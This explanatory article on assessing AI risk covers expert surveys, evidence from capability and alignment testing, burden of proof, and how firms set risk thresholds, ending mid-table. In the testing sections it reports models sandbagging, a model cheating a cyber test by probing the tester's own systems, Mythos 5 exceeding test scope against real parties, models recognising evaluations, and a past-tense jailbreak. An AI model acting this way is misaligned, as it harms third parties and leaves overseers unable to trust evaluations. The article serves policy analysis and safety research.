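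The study covered 24 risks, including discrimination, loss of privacy and AI-enabled weapons. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among the five levels according to how likely they thought each level of harm was by September 2030. They did this first for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks. For 18 of the 24 risks, they put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more on average.

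Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (developers or states racing each other), and weapons and cyberattacks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. Concentration of power scored 3.47 and false information 3.44. Although these averages are almost identical, dangerous capabilities had a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and false information 12.8%. The chance of catastrophe is usually more informative than average severity for deciding whether to withhold a model.

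The experts then repeated the exercise for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks. Five risks stayed above 10%, three at 12% (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two at 11% (unemployment and inequality, and concentration of power). None of the 24 fell below 5%. The drop shows that the experts expect sensible measures to help. But the researchers kept the description short to avoid steering the answers, so the experts may have had very different policies in mind, and the results don't show which ones they expect to work.

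There are good reasons to think the probabilities are too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and these experts rated only the risks they specialised in. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. Much of the gap between the survey and the tournaments may come from definitions, since one tournament required 800 million deaths, whereas on the five-level scale losses of $20 billion a year for five years could count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues say their results are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, and warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line.

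The experts did not estimate the combined chance of at least one catastrophe across the 18 risks. It would be 85% if each risk had a 10% chance and all were independent, but the risks are probably connected. A developer also can't use 21.5% as the probability p in its own decision, because the experts were estimating harm from all the world's AI over five years, not from one model. The study is more useful for comparing risks, although the top five are too close to rank by average severity.

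### Why the worst risk need not come first

A milder risk should sometimes come first because it is more urgent or easier to reduce. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how easily each risk could be reduced, so their severity ranking does not establish which risks to address first. The ranking also differs from what worries experts most. Overreliance on AI came 20th for severity but 8th when all the experts chose their top three concerns.

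The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, sets priorities by rating risks on both urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on how often harm is already occurring, how fast it can spread and how much time remains to intervene. Consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. The table gives one AI risk for each of the four combinations. The meeting-notes tool is an invented example.

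| AI risk | Urgency | Potential consequences | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams using cloned voices | High | Limited in each case | Act quickly to contain the harm, warn likely targets and help victims |
| Fewer jobs for young workers | Lower | Widespread, building up over years | Monitor for years, and adjust training and support for changing jobs |
| A new model that might help someone make a pathogen | High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Test before release, then add safeguards, restrict use or postpone; keep the means to shut it down |
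| A meeting-notes tool that credits remarks to the wrong person | Low | Limited and easy to correct | Routine checks and periodic review |

Voice scams are already happening. Since April 2025 the FBI has recorded campaigns in which attackers imitate senior US officials to get access to accounts, information or money. The evidence on jobs is less clear. The Bank of Korea found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Of those jobs, 268,000 were in industries highly exposed to AI, but the bank could not separate AI's effect from other changes in hiring.

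Of the four risks, only the pathogen risk already seems to warrant decisive intervention, though the others could later. If scammers adopted a voice-cloning service faster than phone companies and banks could block them, withdrawing the service might be the only quick way to contain the harm. The meeting-notes tool would need to be reassessed if courts began using it to record testimony. The World Internet Conference recommends reassessment when a system's use expands greatly, when it enters high-stakes settings or when similar incidents cluster.

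The grid has no numerical cut-offs, so it can cover harms that are difficult to count, but two careful people can place the same risk differently. The pathogen model has not harmed anyone, so it is urgent only because little time remains before release and the harm could spread fast. The World Internet Conference gives no rule for combining these considerations. The grid also leaves out likelihood and the cost of responding, so a far-fetched catastrophe and a well-supported one can receive the same grade. It helps people decide which risks to examine first and what kind of response to prepare, but deciding whether to withhold a model still requires an estimate of how probable the danger is.

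### Sudden and slow harm

Both a severity scale and a grid are easier to use for a sudden event than for a standing harm, which continues across many people with no single event to mark its start. Chin similarly treats sudden and gradual loss of control over AI as separate catastrophic risks, because they lead to a similar outcome in different ways and different measures would interrupt them.

The severity of a slow harm depends on the period measured. Suppose bad medical advice from AI systems contributes to 30 deaths a month. Over one month, the harm is "substantial" on the five-level scale. Over five years at the same rate, it amounts to 1,800 deaths and is "severe". A fair comparison with a sudden disaster measures both over the same period. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) accounts for duration by plotting 12 scenarios on two axes, severity and persistence, with economic impact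 as a rough measure.

Slow harms can also look like benefits at first. In an experiment that the World Internet Conference describes, nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics, some with an AI tutor that could give them the answers. Those students did better in practice, but after they lost access to the tutor, they scored about 17% lower in exams than students who had never used AI.

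When a harm develops slowly, people have time to study and correct it, which is a good reason to prefer monitoring to a halt. But a slow harm also has no deadline by which someone must decide. Its later effects may also be worse than the ones people are counting. Chin's example is mass unemployment leading to political instability, which a tally of lost jobs would not include.

### Distress and dignity

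Some harms have no natural unit of measurement. If someone uses AI to make a fake sexual image of a teenager and sends it round her school, there may be no physical injury or financial loss. The five-level scale has ten columns, but none for distress or humiliation. In the privacy column, a breach affecting up to 1,000 people is "minor", so a case with one victim would probably rank no higher, however badly it affected her.

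One method of counting distress alongside deaths, mentioned in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, scores each affected person from 0 to 1 according to how much their health has suffered. If 100,000 people each scored 0.01, the total would be 1,000, the same as for 1,000 people at the maximum score. However, the total depends on the choice of 0.01, and many people would reject the idea that enough mild distress can equal a death.

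Another remedy is to rank harms without measuring how much worse one is than the next. *AI Harmonics* (2025) does this for groups harmed by AI, ordering them by the severity of the harm. People can often agree on a ranking even when they would not agree on a price. But a ranking can't be used in the formula for an action threshold, which requires the size of the loss.

Grey and Segerie reproduce a scheme by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that separates how many people a harm reaches from how deeply it affects each of them. Depth runs from "imperceptible" through "endurable" to "crushing", which includes a permanent and drastic fall in someone's quality of life. On that scheme, the fake image could be a crushing harm even if it affects only one person. Keeping breadth and depth separate seems better for decisions about intervention than combining them into one score, even though someone must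 then weigh a deep harm to a few people against a shallow one to many.

### Present harms or irreversible ones

People who want present harms ranked first can point to victims. The OECD's monitor of media reports recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in 2026 by the end of August. Media coverage affects these totals, so they do not measure how fast harm is growing, but they clearly show that it is happening. People can also check whether a remedy for a present harm works, which is much harder with a disaster that has never occurred. Chin cites a similar argument that resources should go to the risks of more limited software before those of hypothetical superintelligence. Many present harms are also irreversible for the people who suffer them, even if society recovers, as when a patient dies waiting for a kidney.

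The case for prioritizing irreversible harms is that society can learn from other mistakes. After a wave of fraud, banks can improve their checks and repay some of the victims. Grey and Segerie point out that after an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity could never recover, nobody could use the lesson to build better safeguards. Prevention therefore has to start before there are any victims and work the first time.

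Neither argument is enough to decide which harm to address first. An irreversible harm may be unlikely, and more effort may do little to reduce a harm that is already happening. The two often need different people anyway, since a bank's fraud investigators cannot test whether a model knows how to make a pathogen. When they do compete for the same staff, the choice should depend on what would be lost by waiting. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights next week, its safety team should test for irreversible dangers first. If release is a year away, the team can spend this month on a harm that is affecting users now. There will always be another present harm, however, so the team should also set a date for testing and keep to it when new incidents occur.

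## Weighing the evidence before harm has occurred

A team that tests a model for irreversible dangers has to decide how much weight to give its results before any harm has occurred. The evidence at that stage comes from capability tests, trials with human volunteers, studies of how the model tends to behave, threat models and expert opinion. Nearly all of this evidence is more useful for showing that a danger exists than for ruling one out.

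### What a model can do

A capability test counts how many tasks a model completes, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. A success is strong evidence that the model can do that task, but weaker evidence that someone could use the model to cause harm, because real targets have defenders and real attacks have steps that the test leaves out.

Test scores do not reliably predict how useful or how risky a model will be in practice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evaluation gap" in the second *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. Shortcuts on multiple-choice questions can inflate a score. In experiments, models have also done worse in tests than they do elsewhere, which researchers call "sandbagging". Some faults do not affect the score. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, models that researchers had tuned to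 sound warm made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often than more reliable versions, yet had similar benchmark scores.

A model can also cheat on a test, and a pass obtained that way overstates the skill the test was meant to measure. In one cyber test at the UK AI Security Institute, a setup mistake had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own test systems. The institute treats the number of cases it detects as a minimum because its monitor may miss some. The cheating is still useful evidence about how the model behaves.

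Researchers measure how much a model adds to what people can already do with a search engine by giving it to some volunteers and not to others. A test of the model alone cannot show this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic code. Of those who could use language models, 5.2% completed the whole sequence, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

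This result offers limited reassurance because the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that people with the models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as those without them. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have hindered the novices or more than doubled their chance of success. The volunteers were beginners using models from mid-2025, so the result may not apply to trained biologists or later models.

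### What a model tends to do

A capable model poses a different danger if it misuses its abilities without anyone asking it to. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls testing for this a significantly harder scientific problem than testing capabilities, because evaluators must establish whether the model will misbehave when it has the chance.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an example in which the institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

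Nine runs are enough to show that the tendency exists, but they do not give its rate in ordinary use, where the tasks are different and the safeguards are on. If the model had misbehaved in only 1 run in 100, testers would have had about a 65% chance of seeing nothing wrong in 43 runs. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100, they need about 300 runs without a failure. For a rate below 1 in a million, they need about 3 million. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 200 could pass the 300-run test, and if people then gave it a million similar tasks a day, it would misbehave 5,000 times daily.

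### From an ability to a harm

A threat model lists the steps by which an AI model's capabilities could lead to harm. In an invented example, an attack has five steps and analysts give each a 50% chance of success, so the whole attack has about a 3% chance. If they gave each step a 70% chance, the whole attack would have about a 17% chance, so a modest disagreement about each step produces a large disagreement about the whole attack. Multiplying the chances also assumes that the steps are independent, but an attacker skilled enough for the first step is probably better than average at the others.

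Threat models are useful for finding the step at which a safeguard would stop an attack, but much less useful for showing that no attack is possible, because they include only the routes somebody thought of. The method comes from engineering. In 1975, the US Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a nuclear accident by breaking the accident into smaller failures and giving each a probability. As Jackson and colleagues point out, this depends on analysts identifying in advance the ways a system might fail, which makes it a poor fit for AI models that people use for almost anything. Most work on catastrophic AI risk describes scenarios without assigning probabilities to them.

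Experts can supply the missing numbers, but Jackson and colleagues note that well-calibrated estimates are difficult to get. An expert is well calibrated if, for example, about a tenth of the events to which they give a 10% chance actually happen. Nobody can check this for AI catastrophes, and the gap between the estimates of the specialists in the Delphi study and those from the forecasting tournaments is a reason for caution. An expert's estimate also usually rests on tests and threat models that the decision-maker already has. If ten experts have all read the same test report, a decision-maker who treats their estimates as independent evidence counts that report ten times.

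### Why a clean result proves so little

Testers need only one success to show that a model has an ability, but to show that it lacks the ability, they would have to rule out every prompt, tool and combination of steps that might bring it out.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the developer can choose between two tests. Both wrongly flag 5% of safe models, but the stronger test catches 90% of dangerous ones and the weaker test only 40%. The table uses these invented numbers to show the chance that the model is dangerous after each result.

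| Result | Stronger test | Weaker test |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 67% | 47% |
| No alarm | 1.2% | 6.6% |

An alarm from either test is a good reason to worry, but a clean result is much less reassuring if it comes from the weaker test. With an action threshold of 2%, the developer could release the model if it passes the stronger test but should hold it back if it passes the weaker one.

There is good reason to fear that many real tests are closer to the weaker one. A common method is red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and look for ways to make the model do harm. Bengio and colleagues warn that failing to find risks this way does not mean the risks are low, particularly when the testers had limited access or resources. What a red team finds depends on its members, their instructions, the number of attempts they make and the tools the model can use. Small changes can matter a great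 deal. For example, researchers have got round safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

Test results that show no problem also go out of date. Developers increasingly improve models after the initial training, for example by giving them more computing power to work on each answer. A test run without those techniques may not show what the same model can do a few months later.

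When a test finds no dangerous capability, how far the model fell short and how hard the testers tried are often more informative than the pass itself. If a model with good tools and skilled help cannot solve beginners' hacking exercises, it is very unlikely to break into a well-defended bank. If it narrowly fails the hardest exercises, a little more effort might be enough for it to solve them.

### When models recognise tests

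Behaviour in a test is a good guide to behaviour in use only if the model acts the same way in both. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. By December, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one test, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

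The 96% figure makes good behaviour harder to interpret, but it does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. A model can consider that possibility and reject it, or accept it and behave as usual. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 in 5 runs when it thinks the situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspected a test in 96% of runs, it would misbehave in fewer than 1 run in 100, and evaluators would probably see no misbehaviour in a series of 43 runs.

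Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. More runs of the same test cannot settle this, because the models would behave well in it either way. If they behaved well only because they recognised the evaluation, they could behave worse after release.

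Bad behaviour remains important evidence even if the model thinks the situation is artificial. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the institute's test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An evaluator who excused the attacks because the model believed they were harmless would have relied on a belief that the model did not hold consistently. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

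### The evidence dilemma

Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do little good or cause harm. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may expose society to a danger they could have reduced.

Part of the problem is that the best models improve noticeably from month to month, whereas major legislation usually takes years. Another part is that developers keep to themselves much of what they know about a model's training data, the problems that arose during development and the results of internal tests. They also have internal models that are more capable than anything outsiders can study. Independent researchers cannot easily repeat the work, since developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

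In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly run into the problem of wasted effort with its own voluntary policies. When the company wrote a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, minor requirements were likely to take up 95% of the compliance work, and the list was likely to omit some of the biggest dangers. Anthropic could rewrite its policy, but a legislature would find it much harder to rewrite a law.

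The dilemma is most severe for lasting restrictions and irreversible releases. It is less severe for measures that are easy to reverse, such as a two-week hold on a release, and for those that produce evidence, such as a duty to publish test results. In 2025 several developers could not rule out through testing that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards instead of withholding them.

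### How much proof policy needs

Most people in this debate want policy to follow evidence, but they disagree about what governments should do while the evidence is incomplete. Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor take three different positions in their work, yet all helped to write the *International AI Safety Report*, so the disagreement is not mainly about which studies exist.

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue that policy should reflect scientific understanding instead of hype and should also speed up the production of evidence. Governments could encourage testing before release, require large developers to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. The best argument for this approach is that a rule aimed at the wrong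 danger uses up money, expertise and political support that the right rule will need later. Amodei's 95% is an example of what the approach tries to prevent.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Researchers find it easier to document harms that are familiar and simple to measure, and companies can choose what to disclose. A new kind of danger may therefore have little evidence behind it for reasons unrelated to its severity. Casper and colleagues also note that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. They conclude that AI regulation should first aim to make risks easier to identify and study, and list 15 goals for doing so.

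The history of tobacco and fossil fuels is a good reason to be suspicious when a company that controls the evidence complains that there is too little of it, but a weaker reason to believe in any particular AI danger. Scientists had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer when cigarette makers were demanding more, whereas the evidence for many possible AI catastrophes is thin. Tobacco and fossil fuels are also famous examples because the warnings about them were right. A fair comparison would include technologies that people feared but that turned out to be safe, which are easier to forget.

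Casper and Bommasani largely agree on the immediate steps. Both want governments to make developers disclose more, which a government can do without deciding who is right about catastrophe. Their disagreement matters more when a government is considering a restriction before the evidence is available.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are sceptical of such restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. They prefer resilience, society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. A model asked to write an email may have no information about whether it is for marketing or part of a fraud, so they would rely more on defences such as email filters. Restricting advanced AI to a few trusted developers could also make society more fragile,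 by concentrating power and creating single points of failure.

Their approach has a big advantage when nobody knows the probability of danger, because better software security and faster fraud detection are worth having even if the feared AI attack never comes. A false alarm also does much less harm, since nobody has to withdraw a useful product.

Resilience takes time, however, and depends on surviving the first failure. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe also applies to defenders. A hospital may need years to replace insecure software, while a criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out. People have also taken up general-purpose AI faster than personal computers, according to Bengio and colleagues, although using a chatbot is a much smaller change than reorganising a company around AI. Resilience is probably the better long-term investment against fraud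 and most cyberattacks, but with an engineered pandemic, the first failure could kill a great many people before anyone learned from it. A temporary restriction can help in both cases by giving defenders time to prepare.

Amodei's position has changed with the evidence. He thinks transparency laws were right in 2023 and 2024, when it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them. He now wants binding rules, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview revealed the danger that advanced models pose to cybersecurity. Under his proposal, independent testers would have to examine every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism. Amodei compares this to how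 the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

The case is strongest for cybersecurity, where the evidence comes from a real model. Amodei says only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI autonomy may not be far behind, yet his proposal would let the government block models for any of the four risks. Testing is how a government finds out whether a danger has arrived, which could justify covering all four, but this supports compulsory tests more easily than blocks.

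The comparison with aircraft is also imperfect. Regulators can require an aircraft to meet a numerical standard of reliability because engineers know a lot about how its parts fail. Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists cannot yet give a comparable assurance that a model will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. An AI certificate would therefore provide less assurance than an aircraft's, at least for now. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the proposal, since a large company can afford compulsory testing more easily than a small rival, though the same rules would let the government block Anthropic's own products. These objections don't defeat the proposal, but officials would often have to base decisions on test results that can be interpreted in more than one way.

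### Who must prove what

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The strong precautionary principle places that burden on the developer, but the government could bear it instead.

The next table applies both rules to three invented cases, again with an action threshold of 2%. Each range contains all the probabilities of danger that the evidence reasonably supports.

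| Probability of danger | Government must show danger | Developer must show safety |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 40% | Hold back | Hold back |
| 0.5% to 10% | Release | Hold back |
| 0.1% to 1% | Release | Release |

Who carries the burden of proof affects the decision only when the range of plausible risk estimates includes the threshold for intervention. In that case, people who agree about every test result can still reach opposite decisions because they assign the burden differently. Limited evidence tends to produce wide ranges, so the burden matters most for new capabilities and for disasters that have never happened.

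Amodei's essay could be read as placing the burden of proof on either the developer or the government. It says that the government should block models that "do not meet high standards of safety", which suggests that the developer must show that its model is safe. The more detailed proposal would allow a block if the government determines, in light of independent testing, that a model presents unacceptable risks, which seems to put the burden on the government. If the tests are inconclusive, the first version would prevent release and the second would permit it.

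The burden of proof also affects how much evidence there will be, because developers control most of it. If officials must prove danger, a developer benefits from testing less, since that leaves officials with less evidence to use. If the developer must prove safety, its product is delayed until it has good evidence. OpenAI in effect accepted the burden of proving safety when it paused work on Astra.

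But proving that a model is safe means proving that a danger is absent, and the available tests are worst at that. A strict burden of proof could amount to a ban, and it is even harder to meet when models recognise that they are being tested. It could also favour the largest companies, which can pay for the most testing. A sensible compromise, close to Sunstein's anti-catastrophe principle, is to put the burden on the developer when the possible harm is both catastrophic and irreversible. The government can reasonably carry the burden for harms that people can detect and repair, because it can still act once evidence appears.

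Under either rule, unless someone has specified how rigorous a test must be, an official can reject any evidence of safety, and a developer that judges its own models can rely on evidence that is very weak. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check, before a model is released, a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

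## Writing a threshold in advance

Writing a threshold in advance requires choosing what to measure, what level is too high, and what happens when a model crosses that level.

### Compute, capability and risk

AI thresholds are based on the computation used to train a model, what the model can do, or how much harm it is likely to cause. The table's example of a risk threshold is invented.

| Threshold | Example | When someone can check it | How it fails |
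|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | More than 10²⁵ operations in training (the EU's AI Act) | Before training, from the developer's plans | Computation is only a rough guide to ability |
| Capability | The model can help a novice make a known biological weapon | Once there is a model to test | Tests can miss an ability, and ability alone does not show how likely harm is |
| Risk | The model raises the yearly chance of a $10 billion cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points | Once someone has estimated the risk | Estimates are unreliable and easy to bias |

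The EU uses its compute threshold to identify which developers must test their models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. It does not require them to stop. Any fixed number goes out of date as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would take a 27th of that after three years. It would then fall below the EU's threshold despite being just as capable.

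Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds but harder to use. A risk threshold limits harm directly, so a company can apply the same limit to cyberattacks and pandemics. With separate capability thresholds, it might accept a hundred times more risk from one than from the other without noticing. A risk threshold also lets developers find the cheapest way to stay below it.

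The risk is hard to estimate because there have been few incidents to learn from. Companies know what their models can do, but governments know more about who might misuse them. A company that wants to release a model can also pick the assumptions that give a low estimate.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a model. If a risk estimate exceeds the limit, a company could still have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests. If risk estimates become more reliable, companies could rely more on risk thresholds.

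This approach still relies on an unreliable estimate, and an error in that estimate will put the capability threshold in the wrong place. But the company makes the estimate before a particular launch depends on it, and outsiders have time to challenge it.

### From an acceptable harm to a test

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to derive a test for cyberattacks from an acceptable level of harm. They want a minimum threshold that every company could adopt and outsiders could check. Many of the inputs are their own guesses, meant to illustrate the method.

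The calculation starts with a limit of $1 billion of extra harm a year, a figure taken from California's SB 53, although that law applies it to a single incident. The harm that cyberattacks do without AI is estimated at $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI's total for 2024 was only $16.6 billion, but that covers only losses reported to the FBI.

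Next, they divide the $500 billion among ten risk channels, which are different kinds of attack. For each channel:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

For phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, which comes to $80 billion a year. They assume that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add 20% more attempts, and that 12% of the extra attempts would succeed. Those 16 million extra attempts would cause 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion, of extra harm a year. The table gives four of the ten channels.

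| Channel | Yearly harm without AI | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Extra harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account theft | $80 billion | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Email scams against businesses | $85 billion | 15% | 20% | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | $100 billion | 10% | 60% | $12 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | $18 billion | 2% | 0.2% | $0.01 billion |
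| All ten channels | $500 billion | | | $67.9 billion |

The $67.9 billion estimate is for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers. Anterola and colleagues assume that publishing the weights would double the harm, to $135.8 billion, because users could remove the safeguards. Adding safety filters would instead reduce the harm to $39.3 billion, and limiting access to vetted customers would reduce it to $0.32 billion. If only the developer's own staff used the model, the extra harm would be under $0.01 billion.

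The $1 billion limit is about 1.5% of $67.9 billion, so safeguards would have to reduce criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with open access. Auditors can check a vetting scheme against this target, but nobody has shown that any real scheme meets it.

The last step is a test that can trigger the safeguards. Anterola and colleagues propose a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. A model crosses the threshold if it completes the attack within a budget of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). No model did this before 2026. In tests reported that year, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

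The proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, which is meant to stop one lucky attempt from deciding the result. But with the interval it uses, a single success is enough to meet that requirement. The number of attempts matters much more. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing 10 attempts in a row, but only an 8% chance of failing 50 in a row.

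The test also does not match the limit. By the same calculation, a model that never completes the attack would still cause $49.9 billion of extra harm, about 50 times the limit, mainly by helping with phishing and other common crimes. Either the harm estimates are much too high or the test is much too lenient. Anterola and colleagues say their test does not depend on the dollar figures, and justify it by the jump from no completed attacks to some.

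The estimates might be too high because they leave out defenders, who can use AI too. If defenders cancelled all the extra harm from common crimes, a model that never completes the attack would cause $0.25 billion of extra harm, and one with GPT-5.5's success rate would cause $6.25 billion. The test would then fit the limit well, but this fit requires defenders to cancel more than 98% of the extra harm from common crimes. The estimates might also be too low because they count only extra attempts. If the model also raised existing phishers' success rate to 12%, phishing alone would add $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion.

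### Missing numbers in biology

The same formula works for biological weapons in principle, with casualties in place of dollars. An attacker has to plan the attack, obtain an agent, prepare it and release it, and failure at any stage stops the attack. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of planning successfully and a 2% chance of completing all the remaining stages. Its overall chance of success is then 1%. A model that made the planning certain to succeed would raise the overall chance only to 2%, while a model that raised the chance of completing the remaining stages to 20% would raise the overall chance to 10%.

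Anterola and colleagues could not supply values for the formula. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that there is no record for estimating how often people try or succeed. There is no test that covers the whole process, is still difficult for current models and is backed by several organisations. Experts have not agreed on estimates of how much AI helps at the practical stages, where attackers are most likely to fail. Models already score about 52% on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with 22% for experts, but this does not show that a novice could do the laboratory work.

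Anthropic has come closest to testing the whole process, in trials where people write plans with and without a model's help. Plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as unaided plans. The ratio for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic's reviewers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, so these differences may be due to chance.

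Anterola and colleagues describe the trigger they would want. Experts would estimate how much a model helps an attacker at each stage, and a computer would combine their estimates in many simulations. The trigger would fire if the model at least doubled the attacker's chance of success in, for example, a tenth of the simulations (the 90th percentile), and if it helped mainly at the practical stages. The rule is cautious because so few simulations need to show a doubling, but nobody can apply it until the estimates exist.

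### When AI speeds up AI research

For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of progress instead of harm. Faster progress could make every other danger arrive sooner, but there is no precedent for estimating the damage.

They compare the wording that three companies use. OpenAI's threshold is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years would have. Google DeepMind refers only to progress "substantially accelerating". If "several months" means three, the first two come to the same amount of extra progress:

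- Five times the usual rate for 3 months gives 15 months of progress, 12 more than usual.
- Twice the usual rate for 12 months gives 24 months of progress, also 12 more than usual.

Under one proposal, a company crosses the threshold when its models improve at least five times faster than the past trend for at least three months, as measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of the index, the top score among its models rose from 145 to 161 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview came out, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was 16.4 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times faster and did not cross the threshold.

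The proposed minimum has a serious gap. A company that improved its models four times faster than the trend would make four years of progress every year and never cross it. By the time a company has three months of data at five times the trend, it has already made 15 months of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) might catch such cases sooner, because its threshold is also met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

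### Updating the estimate

The calculation for cyberattacks treats the ten channels as separate, although a password stolen by phishing can be the first step in a ransomware attack. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends a method that can include links between channels. It also criticises companies' cyber thresholds for using undefined words such as "meaningful", and for treating a model as safe on one side of a line and dangerous on the other.

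The method is a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain facts in which arrows show which facts affect which others. An analyst chooses the facts, draws the arrows and gives each fact a probability that depends on the facts leading to it. The probabilities can come from tests, crime records and experts. When new evidence changes one probability, a computer recalculates the rest.

A small network with invented numbers shows how this works. There is a 40% chance that a new model writes phishing messages as well as an expert. If it does, there is a 30% chance that phishing losses will exceed an agreed limit this year, and if not, a 5% chance. The overall chance is

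0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15, or 15%

A test then raises the chance that the model writes expert-level messages to 90%, which raises the chance that losses exceed the limit to 27.5%. If the developer had agreed to add safeguards above 20%, it would now have to add them. The developer can also use the network to infer the model's ability from the losses. If losses exceeded the limit and there had been no test, the chance that the model wrote expert-level messages would be 0.12/0.15, or 80%.

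Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their example. Phishing relies on social engineering, or manipulating people, which they consider one of the most important areas for risk thresholds. In one experiment they cite, 54% of people clicked on links in automated, personalised messages. The rate was the same for messages written by human experts and 12% for traditional phishing. They do not propose a definitive threshold. A network also needs regular maintenance, and its results depend on inputs that may be little more than guesses for newer dangers. Its main advantage is that critics can see which guess affects the result most and dispute it.

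### Three frameworks on biological weapons

Companies' safety frameworks rely mostly on capability thresholds. Biological weapons are the best risk for comparing them, because Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.0).

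| Company | Threshold | Safeguards | Can it stop development? |
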